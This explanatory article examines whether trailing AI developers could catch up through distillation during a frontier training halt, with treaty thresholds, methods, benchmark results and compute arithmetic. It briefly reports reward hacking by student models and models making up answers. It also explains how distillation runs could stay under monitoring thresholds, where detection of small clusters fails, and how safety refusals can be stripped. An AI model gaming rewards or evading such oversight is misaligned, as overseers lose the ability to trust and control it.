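# Catching up by distillation while frontier AI training is halted

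## What a training halt stops and what it leaves in use

A halt on frontier AI training, also called a moratorium or a pause, is an agreed or imposed stop to the very large computations companies use to make new AI models. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, make them, and each new one takes thousands of specialised chips. People who want a halt expect stronger models to bring catastrophic risks, such as engineered pandemics or machines that escape human control, before anyone learns to manage them. No government has agreed to a halt so far.

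A halt usually stops developers from making new frontier models but lets people keep using existing ones. Developers who trail the leaders can then train their own models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation, and gain on competitors who are not allowed to train anything better in the meantime. How much of a problem this is depends first on exactly what the halt forbids, which is hard to understand without knowing how developers make a model.

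### How developers make a frontier model

A modern language model is a very large mathematical function with hundreds of billions to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts those numbers until the function gives useful output. Pre-training comes first and usually takes the most computation. Developers have the model predict what comes next in a very large body of text and other data, and adjust the parameters slightly after each error. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. Post-training is any training after that. Developers may fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, in which a scoring process grades the model's attempts and developers adjust the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

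Inference means running a trained model to get answers, which doesn't change its parameters. Some developers keep their models on their own servers and sell inference through an API, a paid interface that outsiders send requests to. Others publish the parameters, and anyone with the hardware can then run and modify these open-weight models.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation), but the trained model can run on a cluster of only a few, according to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*. Barnett puts the size of the top open-weight models' parameters at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk.

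Barnett concludes from this that governments should focus on controlling training. Frontier training happens in a few very large buildings, while controlling inference would mean watching every small cluster able to run a dangerous model. Governments also could not rely on deleting a dangerous model after training, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Ordinary training already produces many copies, since developers hold many instances of the parameters on different chips and save checkpoints along the way.

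### Why the limits count FLOP

Any halt needs a line between forbidden and permitted training. Most proposals draw it with a compute cap, a legal limit on the number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP, that a developer may use to train a model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, proposes limiting the FLOP used in training rather than what a model can do. Limiting capabilities would make more sense in principle, but MIRI has explained on the forum LessWrong that a developer learns a model's capabilities only after training it, which may be too late if the model is dangerous. Anyone who knows the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run can calculate the total FLOP before training begins.

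Many proposals include tests of finished or half-finished models, the obvious alternative to a FLOP threshold. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed such testing and found it immature. Small changes to a test's wording can change a model's score substantially, and no set of tests can cover every way a model might do harm. The paper treats a FLOP threshold as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, because more training computation tends to go with more capability. Computation also requires hardware that inspectors can find and count.

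Training FLOP is a fairly poor stand-in for a model's capability, by MIRI's own account. Scaling laws relate training FLOP to a model's error in predicting text, but nobody has a reliable way to forecast from that error whether the model could, for example, do AI research. The laws also assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and both have been improving quickly. One widely used estimate, from Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of fixed size can achieve after two years what used to take nine times as much computation. Barnett cites estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

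Finke (2026) concludes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training computation will not by itself pause AI development, even if it is set below what developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms will keep producing better models. A stronger model's answers can also serve as training data, and a FLOP cap does not limit their quality.

### The MIRI draft agreement

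Proposals for a halt differ greatly in their details. The most fully worked out is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty that MIRI's Technical Governance Team published in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would hold off superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can build it safely, which the team thinks may take decades. A technical body would run inspections, and either government could veto its decisions.

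The draft has four numerical limits.

| Limit | Level | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 FLOP | No training run may exceed it |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 FLOP | No post-training run may exceed it |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 FLOP | Above it, developers must report a run in advance and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Chip cluster limit | 16 H100-equivalents | Any larger cluster must sit in a declared, monitored facility |

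A "training run" here means any computation that optimises a model's parameters, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It does not include inference. Which parts of a distillation project count towards the limits is a harder question, covered in a separate section.

The Strict Threshold is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training used about 3×10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, and about 5×10^24 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B. A run at the threshold would cost around a million dollars. The European Union's AI Act starts to treat a general-purpose model as a systemic risk at 10^25 FLOP, which brings extra duties but no ban. Other treaty proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would start regulating anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

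MIRI set the limit as low as 10^24 FLOP mainly because nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could take over AI research. The team also assumed that one or two years would pass before any such treaty took effect, and that each FLOP would yield more capability by then. They acknowledge that the limit is a bet that nobody could reach superintelligence within it using the algorithms and data that exist when the treaty begins.

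The cluster limit exists to make the FLOP limits enforceable. Sixteen H100s, which are NVIDIA data-centre chips, cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory might own. Scher and colleagues calculate that an unmonitored cluster of that size would perform about 1.6×10^16 operations a second, assuming low-precision arithmetic and chips that are busy half the time. It would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, which the team regards as slow enough to deter cheating. At the same rate, it would reach 10^23, the post-training limit, in about ten weeks, which a patient developer could easily wait out.

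Finding every cluster of that size is harder. Scher and colleagues concede that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too, but that 1,000 is unclear and the search may become quite difficult below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reach a similar view in *How to Catch a GPU*, which sorts the enforcement measures in eight proposals. They think that if the relevant facilities became much smaller, inspectors could still keep control of chips already under monitoring and track new ones out of the factory, but detection of hidden chips would fail first. Satellites reliably spot sites above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s, and may miss smaller ones. The legal limit is hundreds of times lower than that, so finding the clusters in between depends on sales records, inspections and whistleblowers.

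FLOP limits alone would not restrict progress in methods, so the draft also restricts research. Parties would have to stop work on general training methods that significantly raise capability or sharply cut the computation needed. Runs above the Monitored Threshold could use only techniques on an approved list. One of the team's reasons is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

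Existing models stay in service, but any further training of them counts as post-training under the draft. As of mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Developers had published the parameters of many of them, and Scher and colleagues see no feasible way to stop people running those models. They also see benefits in keeping old models running. Countries would have more reason to sign if they could keep using their chips for services such as ChatGPT.

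This rests on a judgement, made in August 2025, that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to bring superintelligence much closer. Negotiators would have to reassess this for the models in use when a halt began. If those models did seem capable enough, the draft would be too weak, and its framers say that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

Two other arrangements have similar names. In the conditional halt that Scholefield and colleagues propose, developers may train above a threshold under strict audit, and a network of national AI safety institutes can pause the work if it finds the risks unacceptable. The other is a pause by a single company, which leaves every rival free to train a stronger model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists OpenAI's pledge to "halt further development" at critical capability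 levels among several developers' commitments.

### The argument that catch-up undermines a halt

Catch-up means that a trailing developer reaches a capability level the leader has already reached. Some catch-up happens in AI with or without a halt. The worry about a halt is more specific and is easier to test when broken into steps.

1. Existing models stay in use. Under a treaty like MIRI's, the strongest models made before the halt go on answering questions after it. How far this holds depends on the terms for old models (see "Grandfathering: which existing models may stay in service") and on who can reach them (see "Limiting access to the models that could serve as teachers").

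2. Their outputs can train other models. A follower sends the stronger model, the teacher, a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model, the student, on them. What matters is how much of the teacher's ability comes across, and in which kinds of task. See "How a student model learns from a finished one, and how much it gains".

3. This costs far less than the leader paid. The cost has to be low in money and also in FLOP, since a follower inside the treaty must stay under the cap however rich it is. See "How distillation counts against a compute cap".

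4. The leader cannot move on. In ordinary competition the leader trains a successor while others copy the current model, so the followers chase a moving target. A compute cap rules the successor out. It may leave the leader other ways to improve, and if it does, the premise is weaker than it looks. See "How fast the gap closes when the frontier stops moving".

5. So the gap closes. This is meant to follow from the first four steps, and it follows only loosely, because a follower could narrow the gap and then stall below its teacher. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause between two rival countries, splits the follower's progress into its own research and "diffusion" of knowledge from the leader. Distillation would be one channel of diffusion, and Gan's diffusion weakens as the gap shrinks. The same section on how fast the gap closes takes this up.

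6. A closing gap strains the halt. Here the argument turns from engineering to politics. The leading country may come to feel that it is paying for a treaty that hands its advantage to a rival, and a rival near the frontier is better placed for a breakout, in which a party abandons the halt and builds a more capable model before the others can stop it. See "Whether catch-up makes a halt unstable".

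## How a student model learns from a finished one, and how much it gains

The claim that catch-up undermines a halt holds only if a follower can transfer much of a stronger model's ability to its own model. How much it can transfer depends on the method, and the choice of method depends on what the follower can get from the stronger model.

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Anyone who has the model's weights can see all of these numbers, but API customers normally get only the finished text. Some sellers also withhold the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer.

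| Form of distillation | What the follower collects | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | The teacher's probability for every possible next token | Weights, or an API that returns full probabilities |
| Training on written answers | Finished answers | Final answers only |
| Training on reasoning traces | The working as well as the answer | Full traces |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote | Weights, or an API that scores supplied text |
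| Teacher as grader | A mark for each of the student's attempts | Final answers only |
| Teacher-written pre-training text | Problems, explanations, rewritten documents | Final answers only |

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), which showed that the probabilities a trained network gives to wrong answers carry information a student can't get from the correct labels alone. For example, an image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is still many times more likely to do that than to mistake the BMW for a carrot.

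To pass it on, the follower runs the same text through both models and compares their probabilities. For a token i with logit zᵢ, the teacher's probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1 this gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and a higher T flattens them, so that unlikely tokens count for more. Write qᵢ for the student's probabilities at the same temperature. Training then reduces a loss, which is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of probabilities multiplied by T²:

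L = T² × Σᵢ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The loss is zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's and positive otherwise. Raising the temperature T shrinks the corrections that training makes, roughly in proportion to 1/T², and multiplying the loss by T² offsets this.

Suppose the text so far is "The cat slept on the" and the vocabulary has only three words.

| | sofa | chair | moon |
|---|---|---|---|
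| Teacher's logits | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities at T = 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Teacher's probabilities at T = 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Student's logits | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Student's probabilities at T = 2 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| p × ln(p/q) at T = 2 | 0.038 | 0.136 | −0.085 |

The last row adds up to 0.089, and multiplying by T² = 4 gives a loss of about 0.36. The student already ranks "sofa" first. If the follower trained it only on the teacher's written answer, "sofa", training would lower the probability of both other words. Matching the teacher's probabilities raises "chair" and lowers "moon", so the student also learns which alternative is sensible.

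A student model can learn a surprising amount from its teacher's probabilities. Hinton and his co-authors trained a large teacher network to read handwritten digits, and it made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller student network made 146 errors when trained without the teacher and 74 when trained to match the teacher's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single parameter, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because it had learned roughly what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on the other digits.

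In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained teacher and student language models of between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on English web text, and fitted a formula that estimates how well a student will predict text. In that formula, the student's error equals the teacher's error plus a term that shrinks as the student gets larger and trains on more tokens. The teacher's size mattered only through its effect on the teacher's own error.

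In one experiment, distilling from an existing teacher beat ordinary pre-training at the same compute, up to a compute threshold that rose with the size of the student. Above it, ordinary pre-training did better. A halt would favour distillation for developers trying to catch up, because the teachers already exist and a cap would keep their compute budgets small. But the experiment covered only text prediction and models much smaller than the frontier, so any threshold estimated for a frontier-sized student is an extrapolation.

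In experiments with a fixed student, strengthening the teacher improved the student at first and then made it worse, because the teacher's probabilities had become too hard for the student to model. This effect is called the capacity gap. A follower with a weak model may therefore gain less from the best teacher than from a middling one.

Followers can rarely use this method on a rival's closed model, because commercial APIs don't expose the numbers it requires. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, made this point in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects, February 2026). Followers can still use the method with open-weight teachers or their own models.

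### Training on written answers

The simplest alternative is to fine-tune the student to predict the teacher's answers token by token. The follower needs nothing but the final text.

In a well-known early test, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, most of it from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the imitators' answers as equal or better.

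But on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after it was trained on the general conversations. ChatGPT scored 31. When the team instead trained the model on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers similar to those in the test, it scored 27. The imitators had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model before imitation training also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer was also a list 83% of the time.

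Gudibande and colleagues concluded in 2023 that a student model trained by imitation learns little beyond what the collected answers cover, and that a follower would do better to improve its base model, the model produced by pre-training. They allowed that an enormous and more varied set of answers might change this, and followers now have such sets. According to Lambert's RLHF Book lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods*, Stanford Alpaca, the popular training set of 2023, held about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, holds about 10 billion. Open base models have also become much stronger. The 2023 result is out of date as a forecast, but later experiments still find that what a student learns depends on what the answers cover.

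### Training on reasoning traces

The biggest change since 2023 came from models that reason at length before answering. Their reasoning traces contain the method for solving a hard mathematics problem, including false starts and checks. A student model learns almost nothing from the final answer alone, which may be a single number.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed in *s1* that a student model can learn from only 1,000 traces. They sent 59,029 questions to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking model, which still returned its traces at the time, and threw out the questions that smaller open models could already solve. From the rest they chose the 1,000 examples, spread over 50 subject areas, favouring long traces. Only 53.6% of these ended in a correct answer. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for 26 minutes on 16 H100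 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored.

On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, the model scored 26.7% before training and 50.0% afterwards. Its score rose to 56.7% when software stopped it from finishing early at inference and appended the word "Wait". The teacher scored 60.0%, which is only one more correct answer on that set of 30 problems.

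A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so most of the gain probably came from getting the student to use ability it already had from pre-training. Consistent with this, training on all 59,000 examples brought little further improvement, and choosing the 1,000 less carefully made the results much worse.

The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 are a larger and more useful case. R1 is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025. It has 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of which are active for any one token. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped to produce. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares their scores with R1's. In the table below, the last row comes from Muennighoff and colleagues and gives scores for an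 ordinary Qwen model that was not trained on R1's data. MATH is a set of competition math problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
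| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, no R1 data | 32 billion | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |

The 32-billion-parameter student closed about 86% of the gap between the ordinary Qwen model and R1 on AIME, 77% on MATH and 58% on GPQA. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, matched the ordinary 32-billion model on both mathematics tests, but scored 15 points lower on GPQA's science questions, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. A small model seems able to hold ways of working through a problem, but not much knowledge of chemistry and biology.

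Epoch AI describes these students as having learned from R1's token probabilities, but Muennighoff and colleagues and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describe ordinary fine-tuning on R1's text. The second account seems likely to be right, and if so, anyone with access to the full traces could have done the same. DeepSeek also reported that its distilled small models outperformed the small models it tried to train directly by reinforcement learning.

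Newer teachers give a similar result on a smaller scale. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student scored 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone and between 52% and 55% after training on traces. On the harder MATH problems, it scored 11.3% after training on questions and answers alone and between 12.1% and 16.3% after training on traces. Summaries of the traces also helped, but less than full traces. The untrained model scored under 1% on GSM8K, which is suspiciously low, so part of the gain may come from the student learning to format its answers as expected. The MATH result is a more cautious guide to how much a very small student can learn.

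### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student model trained on text its teacher has already written sees only the situations the teacher got into. When the student works alone and makes a mistake the teacher would not have made, it ends up in a situation its training never covered, and it makes further mistakes.

On-policy distillation trains the student on its own answers instead. The student answers a prompt, the follower feeds that answer to the teacher, and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token. Training then lowers the probability of tokens that the student rated much likelier than the teacher did. In the earlier example, at T = 1, the student gives "moon" a probability of 0.11 and the teacher gives it 0.02, so the correction is large whenever the student writes "moon".

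The student gets a correction on every token this way, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole answer. One drawback, according to *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), is that the usual objective rewards agreement with the teacher whether or not it leads to a right answer.

Researchers are now adapting the method to agents, models that use tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter to carry out tasks over many steps. In *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters taught one with 4 billion to do simulated household chores, online shopping and science experiments. The teacher took the opening steps of each task and the student took the rest. After every five training steps, the researchers handed one more of the teacher's steps to the student. They also checked the teacher's guidance against what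 happened later in the task, because advice that suits a strong model may mislead a weaker one that has already made a mistake.

*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) separates two choices, which model produced the history so far and which one produces the next action. In one of the four resulting combinations, the student produces the history and the teacher supplies the next action. A follower could do a crude version of this through an ordinary API by sending the student's transcript and asking what to do next. Full on-policy scoring needs the teacher's probabilities, so in practice the teacher must be open-weight or owned by the follower.

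### Using the teacher as a grader or a writer

In reinforcement learning, a simple program can mark a mathematics answer or run code, but it can't mark an essay, so developers often have a strong model do that. The follower sends the strong model its student's attempt and a marking scheme, and gets back a score. This requires only ordinary access to the strong model's final answers.

A developer can also use a limited number of judgements to train its own grader. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek had its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times, kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner, and trained a reward model on them. A rival's model could supply the same kind of judgements. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the American developer Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude models as graders, one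 of several extraction campaigns described under "Limiting access to the models that could serve as teachers".

A student trained on a grader's scores may find answers that score well without being good. This failure, known as reward hacking, gets worse with scale. Guo and colleagues ran into it and used rewards from a preference model only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in their final stage of reinforcement learning. Cost is another problem for followers that buy access to the grader. Lambert argued later in 2026, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that Chinese developers cannot afford to use the strongest American models as graders throughout a training run, and that the benefit would be modest if they could.

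A teacher can also write text for the student's pre-training or for mid-training, the stage just after it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher who thinks distillation's effect is oversold, concedes that synthetic text from frontier models is a good and fairly efficient way to start a student off in reasoning, especially if developers add it early. The amount of text used in pre-training limits how much a teacher can contribute. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 400 billion tokens from a teacher would be under 3% of the total.

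Followers can get more training data from the model outputs they buy by working in stages. Lambert gives an example in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. A developer uses a GPT model to make a first batch of data and trains a small specialist model on it, such as one that converts PDFs to clean text. The specialist then produces training data in bulk for a third model. It is unclear whether the third model counts as distilled from GPT. Some transfer requires no access to the stronger model. Guo and colleagues found many answers written by OpenAI models among the web pages they had collected to train DeepSeek-V3, and think the model may have learned from them indirectly.

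### How much leading Chinese models owe to distillation

The experiments above use student models that are small or old by current standards. Settling how much distillation would help during a halt would require training the same near-frontier model with and without a rival's outputs, which nobody outside the companies can do. Informed estimates are the best substitute, and Lambert's is the most detailed.

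Lambert started from Anthropic's count of 3.4 million exchanges between Claude and accounts it linked to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 13 million for MiniMax. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. He thought that much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges had almost no effect.

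Even so, he did not think distillation was crucial to the results of the Chinese developers' post-training. The best models now depend on large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the student must generate its own attempts. Generating them takes most of the compute, and another model's outputs cannot replace them. In his later article, he wrote that distillation is mainly used at the start of post-training, when about a million prompts with good completions give the student its first reasoning habits. A long process of filtering, further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning follows. He expects distillation's share of the final performance to keep falling. Distillation helps most when a developer enters a field in which it is far behind, and his example is a benchmark of research-level physics.

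Lambert also disputes that followers need the very best teacher. Teams that build open training sets have had trouble switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller, unexpected model often teaches better. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) is an early direct test of this. It trained identical students on solutions from four different teachers, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, using only tasks that all four had solved. Any difference between the students would then come from how well the solutions teach rather than from how many tasks each teacher can do. If Lambert is right, keeping followers away from the strongest model would slow them less than one might expect.

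Others think distillation contributes more. Anthropic says these companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It published counts of exchanges but no measurement of how much they improved the student models, and it has a commercial interest in the claim. Epoch AI estimates, with little confidence, that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of capability with several times less compute. Its evidence includes Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, using methods that included distillation. Epoch AI doubts that this saving is enough to overcome a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

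These estimates are for a market in which everyone may train as much as they can afford. MIRI's draft would cap post-training, which would limit the reinforcement learning that Lambert gives most of the credit. Distillation would then probably account for a larger share of whatever progress a follower could still make, even if it contributes little today.

### What passes over poorly

Distilled models fall short of their teachers most clearly in breadth of knowledge. The gap shows in the R1 students' science scores and in the Natural Questions results from 2023. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it believes are distilled, often do worse than their larger counterparts on tasks that need a lot of recall. Learning to reason at length from a teacher doesn't make up for missing facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*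 (2025) tested models on 1,000 short factual questions and varied how long they reasoned. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more accurate with longer reasoning, but most of the models did not consistently improve, and some, including GPT-5-mini, made up more answers.

The student's small size explains much of this, so the results may apply less to larger students. In a halt, a follower would presumably use its best existing model as the student. That model would already have most of the general knowledge and enough capacity to learn from the teacher, so it should lose less than a 7-billion-parameter model does.

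Reliability over long tasks is a harder problem. Researchers usually train a student agent on records of the teacher's successful runs, which include its reasoning and actions at each step. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B this way on runs by GPT-4.1 and gave both models a web research task. The teacher moved steadily towards the answer, while the student kept trying slightly different versions of the same failed search. Records of only successful runs contain few examples of a model noticing that it is stuck and changing course.

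*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found a less dramatic version of the same result on real programming tasks. The researchers compared 284 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 498 by SWE-agent-LM-32B, a student trained on that model's runs, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs. The student had picked up every type of action the teacher used, but its behaviour was narrower and more repetitive. The researchers suggest that imitating the teacher more closely might raise the student's success rate. The evidence for this is thin, because the student shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use in the runs where it succeeded and 19.3% in those where it failed.

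*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) attributes an agent's competence to the whole system working under given conditions, and treats any one record as only evidence of that competence. If a follower collects a thousand records of a teacher fixing bugs, the student still has to work out from them what the teacher would do with the next bug.

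Abilities outside the sampled prompts transfer poorly for the same reason. The student that recognised a digit it had never seen had learned from the teacher's full probabilities. A follower with only the teacher's text lacks those probabilities, so its student improves mostly on the kinds of question the follower knew to ask. Lambert notes that good prompts are now often the hardest part of the data to get, especially prompts that come with a working environment in which an agent can act. This would slow a follower that wanted a general copy of a frontier model, but would hardly slow one that wanted a single dangerous skill and knew which one.

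Whether students keep their teachers' safety training, such as refusing to help with weapons or cyberattacks, is disputed. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to retain such safeguards, though it published no test of this. Gudibande and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary toxicity. Their students became less toxic as they trained on more ChatGPT output, because they also learned to decline requests in ChatGPT's style.

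Both could be right, depending on the prompts. A student learns refusals if the follower's data contains them, as everyday conversations do. A follower that collects only mathematics and code gets none, and one that dislikes refusals can delete them. Part of a commercial model's safety also comes from safeguards outside the model. On DeepSeek's own set of 1,120 test questions, R1 gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time by itself and 8.5% behind a filter that screens conversations for risky content. A student trained on R1's text can learn only the model's own behaviour, so it would need its own filter. In a halt, followers' models could end up close to the old frontier in the skills they had sampled but lack much of the protection the original developer added.

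### Why the teacher is usually a ceiling

The KL loss reaches zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so matching probabilities can at best produce a copy. In the formula of Busbridge and colleagues, a student of unlimited size trained on unlimited data ends up with exactly the teacher's error. They saw some students predict text slightly better than their teachers, but they present this as an exception. Training on the teacher's text has a similar limit. If the teacher cannot solve a problem, the follower has no correct solution to collect, and if the follower doesn't filter the answers, the student will also learn the teacher's mistakes. Gudibande and colleagues describe imitation models as roughly bounded by the model they imitate. During a halt, distillation alone can therefore bring many developers up towards the strongest model in service, but not past it.

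A student can surpass its teacher where a machine can check the answers. It can sample many attempts at each problem, keep only the correct ones, and so train on better data than the teacher's average output. It can then continue with reinforcement learning, where the reward comes from the checker instead of the teacher. Guo and colleagues did this without any teacher when they trained R1-Zero, R1's predecessor. They gave DeepSeek-V3's base model problems with checkable answers, had it write 16 attempts at each, and rewarded the correct ones. Over 10,400 training steps, its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A distilled student could start the same process from a higher level, and a halt would restrain it only by limiting the compute for those attempts. Lambert adds that students have also overtaken teachers inside companies, citing a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude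 Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus line, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus. Students have the most room to surpass their teachers in mathematics and programming, which include much of the work of AI research. They have less room in areas such as writing, where Guo and colleagues could not build a reliable checker and used answers written by people instead.

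## How distillation counts against a compute cap

Fine-tuning a mid-sized model on millions of answers from a stronger model can take less computation than the reporting threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. Training a new student model from scratch takes over a hundred times as much and reaches the treaty's cap.

### Fine-tuning an existing model on a teacher's answers

For each token, a language model multiplies every active parameter by some number and adds the product to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations again. For a model with N active parameters, the approximate costs are:

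- generating D tokens: 2 × N × D FLOP
- training on D tokens: 6 × N × D FLOP

These formulas leave out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the extra needed for very long texts, but they are close enough for this purpose. For DeepSeek-V3, with about 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, they give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the estimate by Scher and colleagues.

Anthropic has linked about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese developers. Suppose each exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, and a follower trained a student with 40 billion active parameters on all of them once. That is 3.2 × 10^10 tokens, and the training costs

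6 × (4 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 7.7 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about three-quarters of the 10^22 FLOP threshold at which the draft requires developers to report a run. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, would finish the run in 5.6 days at the speed Scher and colleagues assume.

The teacher also spends computation on writing the answers. AI companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, so suppose the teacher has 200 billion active parameters. Writing the same tokens costs

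2 × (2 × 10^11) × (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP

The teacher uses more compute than the student whenever it has more than three times as many active parameters, assuming the student trains on all the data once.

The table below shows how the results depend on these assumptions. Each row after the base case changes one of them.

| Case | Tokens the teacher writes | Student's training (FLOP) | Teacher's writing (FLOP) | Student's time on 16 H100s |
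|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 32 billion | 7.7 × 10^21 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 5.6 days |
| Student goes through the data twice | 32 billion | 1.5 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 11 days |
| Student has 100 billion active parameters | 32 billion | 1.9 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 14 days |
| Teacher has 1 trillion active parameters | 32 billion | 7.7 × 10^21 | 6.4 × 10^22 | 5.6 days |
| Follower keeps only the best tenth | 32 billion | 7.7 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 13 hours |
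| 10,000 tokens per exchange | 160 billion | 3.8 × 10^22 | 6.4 × 10^22 | 28 days |
| 25,000 tokens per exchange | 400 billion | 9.6 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 70 days |

The length of the exchanges matters most. The base case exceeds the reporting threshold once they average more than about 2,600 tokens, and Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 in the estimates in the previous section. At those lengths, inspectors would have to approve the run, though it would still be under the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training.

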